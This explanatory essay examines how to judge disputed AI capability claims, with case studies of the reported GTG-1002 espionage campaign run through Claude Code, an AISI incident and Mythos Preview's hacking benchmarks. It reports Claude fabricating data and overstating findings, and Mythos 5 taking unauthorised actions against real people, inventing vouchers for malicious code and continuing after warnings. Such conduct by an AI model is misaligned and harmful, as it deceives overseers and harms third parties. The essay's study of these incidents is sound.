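# Resolving disputes over whether a reported AI capability milestone is real

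## What people disagree about when an AI milestone is reported

A capability milestone is reported when someone announces that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done something that, as far as anyone knew, no AI system could do. The milestone may be a break-in to a computer network, a mathematical proof, a finding in biology, or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Other people then reply that the result is wrong, old, mostly human work, or within reach of last year's systems. These objections tend to arrive together, so two people can argue for a long time before they notice that one is talking about whether a proof is right and the other about who should get credit for it.

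Milestones reach the public in several ways. A developer may publish a report or blog post on its own site. Researchers may post a paper, sometimes with their data. After an attack or a malfunction, the company involved or a security firm may publish an incident report. An employee or a user may post a few lines on social media. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a working group of mathematicians and other scholars and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, objects to results announced in press releases and blog posts without a paper or anything else an expert would need to evaluate them.

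Details also get lost as a claim passes from one route to the next. Suppose a paper reports that a model, guided by two specialists, proved a special case of a conjecture (a statement mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved). An employee of the developer then posts that the model "solved" the conjecture. Because the paper makes a narrower claim, a critic can refute the post without refuting the paper, and a defender can't justify the post by citing the paper.

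### The five questions

Most arguments about a milestone mix five questions. Did the event happen as described? Is the output correct? Is the output new? How much of the work did people do? Does the result show an advance over earlier systems? A claim can hold up on some of these questions and fail on others.

Suppose a software company announces that its AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as a web browser, copied a customer database out of a test network. The company's evidence is the agent's own closing summary. An engineer later opens the network's records and finds that the agent never got past the login page. The summary was a hallucinated result, a false or made-up output that a model reports as a success or a fact. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* quotes a mathematician named Williams on how this affects people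 who set research problems for language models: "90 percent of the time it will come up with a solution." People then have to find out which solutions are real, and the model's confidence is a very poor guide.

A reported event can be real even if the result it produced is wrong. For example, a company might release the full log of a run in which its model wrote a forty-page proof without help. Nobody disputes the log, but the proof is invalid because on page 31 it divides by a quantity that can be zero. How hard such an error is to find depends on the field. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that some outputs are easy to check because anyone can run a candidate program, or repeat a numerical calculation if the code still exists. Checking a biological claim usually requires a laboratory, so its correctness may stay unsettled long after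 the announcement.

A model may write a correct proof of a theorem that turns out to have been published decades earlier, so the result is not new. Mossel (2026) explains in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that this is hard to rule out because companies train their models on huge collections of text that outsiders cannot search, and the older result may appear there in another language or formulation. Mossel also describes how the mistake spreads when a user asks the model about a result, the model reports that it could not find it by searching, and the user declares it new. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a similar problem for programs that discover equations from data, because the standard tests often contain famous equations that were probably in the models' training data.

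A result can also be new in some parts and not in others. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) argues for judging novelty claim by claim, since even papers that people regard as highly original are not original in every contribution. The researchers reworded 95 published papers into 380 proposals that looked new, then tested them with the novelty checks that automated research systems use. The checks that rejected the most copied work also rejected the most ideas that human researchers later carried out. In a public dispute, judging a result as a whole can likewise lead people to dismiss new work or accept old work as new. For example, one step in a proof may already be known even though the theorem is new.

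Arguments about novelty often become arguments about priority (who found a result first) and provenance (where the ideas and steps behind it came from). The 1974 article has priority whatever the model did. The question of provenance is whether the model worked the argument out afresh, which would be evidence of mathematical ability, or reproduced the article, which would be evidence of good recall. The finished result may not show which happened. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that tools for marking AI-generated text work on the wording. A theorem or a design has no wording to mark, so its provenance has to be established from records that somebody kept and is willing to show.

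The human share is the part of a result that people contributed by choosing, steering, checking or repairing. Suppose a model names 200 proteins that might be linked to a disease, a biologist with twenty years in the field picks one that nobody had linked to it before, and a laboratory confirms the link. The event is real and the finding is correct and new, but the biologist's choice contributed to it. Some human share remains even in very autonomous set-ups. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments by itself for hours or days, while the researcher still provides the starting idea, corrects the course, verifies the results, decides which are worth publishing and confirms that they are original.

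*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) observes that a sceptic can maintain that humans made all the joint discoveries of people and AI, using AI as a tool. No log could refute this view, because it is about what counts as making a discovery. The question of which steps came from whom at least has an answer.

Finally, people disagree about whether the new system can do more than earlier ones. Suppose a company correctly announces that its new model found a serious flaw in a widely used email program with no human help. A university group then gives the previous year's model the same program, instructions and computing budget, and the older model finds the flaw too. Nobody had asked it to look before. The announcement is no longer evidence of a jump in ability.

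Benchmark scores raise this problem in a way that is easy to miss, because a model always runs inside a harness during the test. A harness is the software, tools and instructions around a model while someone tests or uses it. It assembles the text that the model receives, passes the model's commands to other programs, checks the output and controls when to try again or stop.

People also disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Claude Code, a coding tool from its developer, Anthropic. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) is more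 cautious. It cites another benchmark on which one model's scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in a single harness varied by 16.8 points. It also notes that such figures come mostly from single runs, so part of any gap may be run-to-run variation. Its own tests found harness effects, but their direction differed between models.

The two findings may be compatible, since Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, and a set of twelve is likely to include some weaker ones. Either way, a record score in a new harness could come from a better model, a better harness, or a model and harness that happen to work well together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that anyone judging the model itself test it in several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change.

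### Who gains from a claim, and who can look inside

People who announce a milestone usually have something to gain from it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns policymakers that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. This incentive can affect reported scores even if no one lies. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that the scores developers report for their own models consistently exceed the best open-source results. The gap was two to four percentage points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, and the survey attributes it to prompt design, selection among candidate answers and extra computing, rather than to more capable models. Alarming claims can also help sell a product, since a firm that warns that its model can break into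 banks is telling buyers that the model is powerful.

Critics have interests of their own. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) says that scientists need credit to secure appointments, promotions and funding. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites the sociologist Robert Merton's view that recognition from peers is the only reward science as an institution can give. A mathematician who calls an AI proof derivative may be right, but she may also be protecting the value of her future papers. Rival AI companies have a commercial reason to play down a competitor's success.

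The Leiden Declaration, which has more than 2,600 signatories, openly lists hiring, funding and recognition among the things its supporters stand to lose. It also states that credit should go to humans, not automated systems. Someone who accepts that rule and someone who is counting the model's contributions can agree on everything in the same log and still disagree about who deserves credit.

A motive is a reason to ask for evidence, but outsiders often cannot get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and products. Such material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Companies that give assessors more access typically do so under private contracts, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.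 Some of this secrecy is legitimate, as Brundage and colleagues accept, because certain safety and security details should stay confidential. Some of it is due to commercial interest, which is why "we retreat behind closed doors" with AI proofs, according to Jim Portegies, the mathematician who convened the Leiden working group, in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

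People disagree about how much evidence outsiders should demand. Mossel wants the training code, searchable training data, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and responses made public for any discovery attributed to an AI system. He says no major commercial language model comes with public training data, so under his standard every claim about such a model stays undecided, however strong the rest of the evidence.

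The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine academics who advise AI companies without pay. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks for information that a company could provide without giving its model away, including the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. When a company releases many results at once, AGMAI also asks how the company chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model tried and failed to solve. The number of failures matters a great deal, because solving one problem in five is a much greater achievement than solving one in five thousand.

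People disagree about whether a correct result must come with an account of how it was found. *A Modest Proposal* (2026), a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, argues that a proof alone is not enough and that people who use AI agents should explain in detail how they used them, following the model of experimental science. A commenter objected that a computer-verifiable proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human authors to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit answered that his aim was not reproducibility, and that mathematicians need the account to understand the new tools and decide how to deal with them. The commenter has a point about correctness, which does not depend on how the proof was found. But checking a proof cannot establish where it came from or how much of the work humans did.

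### Kinds of check

People who try to settle these questions have six kinds of check to draw on:

- Release of evidence: the claimant publishes logs, prompts, data or programs, so that others can see what took place and who did what.
- Independent testing: people outside the claimant's organisation run the system or repeat the experiment themselves.
- Baseline comparison: someone gives an earlier or cheaper system the same task and the same effort, to see whether it could have done as well.
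- Expert reading: specialists go through the output for errors and search the literature for earlier versions of it.
- Machine-checked proof: a computer verifies every step of a proof that someone has written in a language made for the purpose.
- A second independent result: another team arrives at the same finding by its own route, without help from the original work.

Machine-checked proofs are usually written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. According to the Lean reference manual, a small core program called the kernel only checks proofs, so faults in the tools that help write a proof do not cause a false proof to be accepted.

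A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the theorem is correct, provided that the theorem written in Lean is the one in the announcement. It does not show whether the theorem matters or whether somebody had already published it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice, with subject experts guiding the work. The recommendation came from 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard in October 2026.

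The checks also take different amounts of time. A computer can check a finished Lean proof quickly, but a search for earlier versions of an idea has no natural end. While that search continues, forecasters often have to decide how far a report should move their estimates.

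## A hacking campaign said to be 80 to 90 percent automated

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in its coding agent, Claude Code. It spent ten days mapping the activity, closing accounts and notifying organisations, and disclosed the campaign on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic claimed a capability milestone, the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

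The operators had built a framework, software that handed tasks to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved each attack from one stage to the next. People picked the targets. Claude surveyed a target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found. A person then read the write-up and decided whether to break in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and chose which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic put the human part at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

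Anthropic also disclosed that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The post also contained an error. It first said the attack made "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second, but the wrong figure had already spread. Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, used it in a column for SC Media to ask how the attackers had paid for so much computing. With the corrected figure, that question mostly doesn't arise.

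### The missing evidence

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that investigators usually include in a report on an intrusion, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers and the signatures of their files. Toby Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations can search their own systems for such traces to find out whether the same campaign hit them.

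Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made this his main complaint. He also pointed out that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders can already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In another post he suggested Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being caught out. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes that post and the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of trying to scare governments into regulation.

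Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. If that is right, Beaumont's suspicion looks weaker, because a company with no evidence would be foolish to say that its partners had seen it. But Klein did not name the recipients, so outsiders could not ask them.

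The indicators could have shown that intrusions took place, from particular computers and with particular tools, but very little about how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic said the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and a network scanner leaves much the same traces whether a person or a model starts it.

To measure the human share of the work, outsiders would need the record of what the operators typed and what Claude did in response. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, came closer than Beaumont to asking for this. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but noted that outsiders didn't know how often people had intervened, where the model had hallucinated, or which tasks standard tools could have done just as well. She wanted prompts, code samples and failures, which Anthropic has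 not published.

Victims and governments could also have provided evidence. In SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, Bell listed what he would look for: indicators, statements from affected organisations, government confirmation, and validation by outside researchers. He wrote within a day of the announcement and stressed that the absence of this evidence did not make the claims false.

The link to China also rests on Anthropic's word. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and a choice of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, but said he could not reveal everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could run a private one, and wondered whether the hackers wanted to be seen. Her point is much more relevant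 to who ran the campaign and why than to how automated it was.

### Did the attackers get better results than everyone else?

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, raised a different objection in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). He refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asked why the models would give these attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

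Tentler seems to have read the figure as a success rate, but Anthropic's figure is the share of the work the model did. A model can do 90 percent of the work in a campaign and fail at most of it, and the results fit that reading. Bell put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent of targets, or three to five break-ins out of 30. The attackers also encountered the hallucinations Tentler complained about.

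Others had reported similar results. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a comparable framework earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The start-up XBOW had used its AI tool to top leaderboards for finding software flaws. Murray shares the doubt about reliability but notes that many tasks in an intrusion resemble programming closely enough that Claude Code should be able to do them. An attacker can also tolerate failures that someone maintaining a payroll system could not, because five successes in 30 attempts still yield five sets of stolen data.

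Tentler's objection is a reasonable one to the stronger claim that the model could have run the campaign without skilled people, but Anthropic did not make that claim in full. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". He also said that Claude did not move from surveying a target to testing its defences until a person had reviewed the findings. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* describes commercial-style packages in which AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, and says these also need a lot of human expertise.

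The made-up passwords do little to weaken Anthropic's claim that Claude did most of the routine work. A false password is easy to catch because the login fails, and the framework could test it by itself in a few seconds. An overstated discovery is harder to catch. If Claude reports that it has found confidential engineering plans and they are in the company's public brochure, somebody who knows the subject probably has to notice. So the hallucinations limit Anthropic's claim at the steps where checking requires judgement.

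Anthropic doesn't say who validated Claude's results. It wrote that the hallucinations required "careful validation of all claimed results", but in its examples a person spends only minutes on review after Claude has worked for hours. That looks like too little time for people to have done the validating, though it is believable if Claude or the framework did most of it.

Hallucinations can increase the automated share if it is measured by counting actions. A model that tries 500 invented passwords adds 500 actions to the automated total.

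Ars Technica asks whether the attackers would have broken into more organisations with traditional methods. Nobody can say from the published facts, because there is no comparable campaign. Even with a low success rate, automation may still be worthwhile for attackers if each attempt now takes little human effort.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

In its report, Anthropic applied the 80 to 90 percent figure to tactical operations and estimated human involvement at "10 to 20 percent of total effort". In its blog post, it applied the figure to "the campaign". Choosing the targets and writing the framework were part of the campaign but hardly tactical operations. If the framework was the hardest part, as Klein said, the blog post's claim is much more doubtful than the report's.

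The basis for the figure is also thin. Anthropic wrote that its analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed the figure, but it didn't show a calculation. A person couldn't type several requests per second, but an ordinary script can send them that fast in an order a person fixed beforehand, so the speed doesn't show who made the choices.

Two worked examples are the closest thing to data in the report. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time is between 86 and 99 percent, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. If longer runs went with longer reviews, the share is about 95 to 97 percent, so the 80 to 90 percent figure does not seem to be simply a share of clock time in those stages.

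Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people, which may be another measure of the automation. If one operator replaced ten people, the saving in labour would be 90 percent, and if two did, it would be 80 percent. Those figures would match the headline, but Klein did not make that connection or say how many operators there were.

A hypothetical campaign shows how much such measures can differ. A group attacks ten companies. Its AI system performs 9,900 actions, such as scans, queries and login attempts, at two seconds each, or 5.5 hours in total. The group's members perform 100 actions, mostly reading reports and making choices, at six minutes each, or 10 hours in total. They had already spent 400 hours building the software. A person would have needed three minutes for each of the AI system's actions, or 495 hours in total.

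| What one counts | AI system's share |
|---|---|
| Actions | 99% |
| Hours spent during the attacks | 35% |
| Hours spent, including building the software | 1% |
| Labour, in hours a person would have needed | 98% |
| The same, including building the software | 55% |

For each company, the AI system lists 20 possible ways in. Exactly one of the 20 works at four of the companies, and none works at the other six. A wrong attempt sets off an alarm, so the group gets one try per company. An experienced member picks the working route at all four, and the group breaks into each of them. If the software had picked at random, the expected number of break-ins would have been 4 × 1/20, or 0.2. The campaign was 99 percent automated by count of actions, but all four break-ins depended on a handful of human choices.

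The campaign needed both the people and the AI system. Without the AI system, the people would have faced 495 hours of extra work and might have attacked only one or two companies. Shares based on what would be lost by removing each contributor need not add up to 100 percent, so a 95 percent share for the people does not mean they did 95 percent of the work.

Labour saved is the relevant measure for a defender who wants to know how many more attacks to expect. Whether an unskilled person could now do this depends on what happens without the expert choices, which Anthropic's percentage doesn't measure. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. It described the group behind this campaign as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

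Two further facts suggest that the human share was larger than the headline implies. Klein said that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. He offered this as a clue to nationality, but it also suggests less autonomy, because software that needed people only occasionally could have kept running overnight. The operators may have had other reasons for keeping office hours, though. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. If an operator broke into a server by hand or used another company's model, that work would be missing from Anthropic's logs, and the estimated AI share would be too high.

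The experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagree less than the headline suggests. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid and thought that existing frameworks and scripting could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but the autonomy probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but said it was new for the AI to largely run the orchestration. Mitrokotsa and Wilkes differ on whether that was an advance. Nobody has published a baseline comparison that could test this, in which the same operators would attack the same targets on a practice network using ordinary scripts in place of Claude.

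### What has happened since

GTG-1002 now appears in security reference works, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry that sorts the campaign into known techniques. Nearly every row cites the same reference and follows Anthropic's description. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, lists 34 reports on the case under a title that includes the word "Reportedly". Among them are the sceptical articles from Ars Technica and BleepingComputer. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, just lists Anthropic's report. All three are useful for finding and classifying the claim, but none adds first-hand evidence. No victim appears to have come forward publicly, and no government appears to have published its own findings.

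Anthropic's later reporting is better. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. In one case, Anthropic matched the activity of a Russia-linked espionage group to methods Microsoft had described separately in July. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts largely applauded the report, though it gave no broad figures on the scale of misuse. Microsoft's work supports the existence of those intrusions but does not by itself confirm what share of them Claude carried out.

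Anthropic also wrote that the method it documented in November 2025 had since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It says that in one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. If these accounts are right, a largely automated campaign is no longer surprising. But they come from the same company and concern other groups and later dates.

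Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the length of the hacking tasks models can finish alone was doubling every few months. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, also improved greatly on such simulations, although AISI found that it could not complete one built around industrial systems.

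Some later evidence involves real networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and came four months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002.

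All this makes the November 2025 claim more plausible than it looked to Tentler at the time, but it is weak evidence about the model GTG-1002 used. The faster models improve, the less a success in 2026 shows about what a model could do in September 2025. It now seems likely that intrusions of roughly the kind Anthropic described took place, but the 80 to 90 percent figure is still Anthropic's own estimate, on a scale it has not defined.

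### Replaying an incident

An incident at AISI itself shows how much more investigators can learn when they have the full record and can experiment with it. In July 2026 AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

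GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed part of this from outside AISI when it agreed that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI also had complete logs of what each model read, wrote and did, so there was little room to dispute whether the event happened or who had carried out each step. The open question was why the agents had acted this way. Mythos 5 may have made an honest mistake, since it had described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise.

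Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the scenario. They summarized the transcript up to just before the model submitted the code, as agents routinely do on long tasks, then added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued from there, while a simulator with no internet access generated the outside world's responses. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

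After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still went ahead in every sample after 16 edits. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25. An honest mistake doesn't explain that pattern very well, because correcting the mistake changed the model's answers but not its behaviour.

Anthropic examined the same incident in parallel and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day in October as AISI's findings. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays, the model began the attack 83 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of the time when researchers inserted notes about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. This is consistent with AISI's result,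 because AISI's replays began with the attack already in preparation. Anthropic also found that once an attack was under way, the model rarely stopped, even with extra information. Warnings seem to work before the model has settled on a plan and to do little afterwards. AISI and Anthropic are sharing the material with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for further review.

The same method could measure how much the human operators contributed in a case like GTG-1002. Investigators would restart from the saved record at each point where an operator made a decision, let the model decide instead, and count how often it chose a route that worked. They could also repeat the test with an older model as a baseline.

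A replay would have to simulate the victims' networks, and models sometimes recognise a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it did so too often. A replay also can't prove that the original break-ins happened, or recover what the operators did outside Claude. AISI had a much easier job because it had set up the test and held the whole record. Anthropic had records of only its own side of an operation run by others, and it had victims to protect. It could still have let an outside group read the transcripts in confidence, as it and AISI arranged in 2026.

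## Whether Claude Mythos was a leap in hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost five months after the GTG-1002 report. Its claim about the model's hacking ability was disputed, as its earlier claim about an attack had been. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes "a leap in these cyber skills" and says the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

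Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven large partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Most people who doubted the claim therefore had no way to test the model. The access programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to fix flaws before other people had equally capable models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for the work.

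They couldn't inspect most of the flaws either. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) said that over 99 percent were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. For some flaws it included a hash instead, a short string computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and check that the text hasn't changed. A hash can prove that Anthropic had written up a flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw is serious or that an older model would have missed it.

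### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Suppose a server copies each visitor's login name into a 96-byte space without checking its length. This flaw lets anyone crash the server by sending a very long name. An exploit is an attack that uses the flaw, for example a name built so that the server runs the attacker's commands instead of crashing. Writing the exploit is usually much harder than causing the crash.

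Carlini and colleagues ran one test that covers both skills. They gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source programs, and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Crashes at levels 1 and 2 mostly reflect finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, caused roughly 250 to 275 of these and one crash at level 3, but never took complete control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a little more than twice as many, and took complete control of ten programs.

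In another test, the models tried to write exploits for flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had patched the flaws in the next version, and the engine ran in a bare command shell, without the sandbox that isolates web pages in a real browser. The 181 successes are therefore not 181 ways to take over somebody's computer. But Opus 4.6 had the same easy target, so the missing defences weaken a claim about real browsers much more than they weaken the comparison between the two models.

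### AISI's tests

AISI was among the outsiders who got to test the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One kind is capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at the expert level, where no model could complete a task before April 2025.

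The other kind of test simulates a whole network. Taking over AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second, completing 16 steps on average. It had the same number of attempts and the same token limit, so the baseline comparison is fair, at least in tokens.

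Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Seven months ahead of trend

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, into one index. This puts models that were tested on different benchmarks on a common scale.

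Scores on this index had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap a little, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is quite uncertain.

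Some people had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion. One is that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the Glasswing partners received a stronger one in April. The difference between versions may also explain why AISI's results on Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation, changed. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete the simulation because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. According to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts.

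The other reason is that many of the benchmarks people used for the comparison were close to saturated, meaning the best systems scored too near the maximum for the scores to separate them. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions, is a clear example. *Section 3*, a copy of the cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, lists perfect Cybench scores for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 succeeded 2 times in the Firefox test and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

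A benchmark can also saturate below 100 percent. CyberGym asks models to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from written descriptions. Epoch AI judged about 5 percent of the descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspected that the highest achievable score in practice was below 95 percent.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two of the harder tests that appeared in May. ExploitBench contains 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with V8's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview got its own code running in 21 cases. No other model did this in the same harness, though one did so twice in a private harness. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, and its standard setting switches the main defences off. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

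Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran its own models on both tests. That is a weakness, but the academics who built ExploitBench checked the transcripts, and a program scored every attempt. The models may also have read about these old flaws in training, but that probably doesn't explain all of the results. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, found that Mythos Preview had carried out an attack plan that he had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique.

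The gap was smaller on a test designed to rule out memorization. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 thefts from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), all of which became public after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview carried out all 12 thefts in simulation and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best Anthropic model.

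There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. It comes from several tests with different designs, in which the models faced the same targets. Whether 7 months counts as a "leap" is partly a choice of words, because the trend was already steep.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is less well supported. The evidence that sceptics cited most came from Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models on flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus among the people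 who quoted the study.

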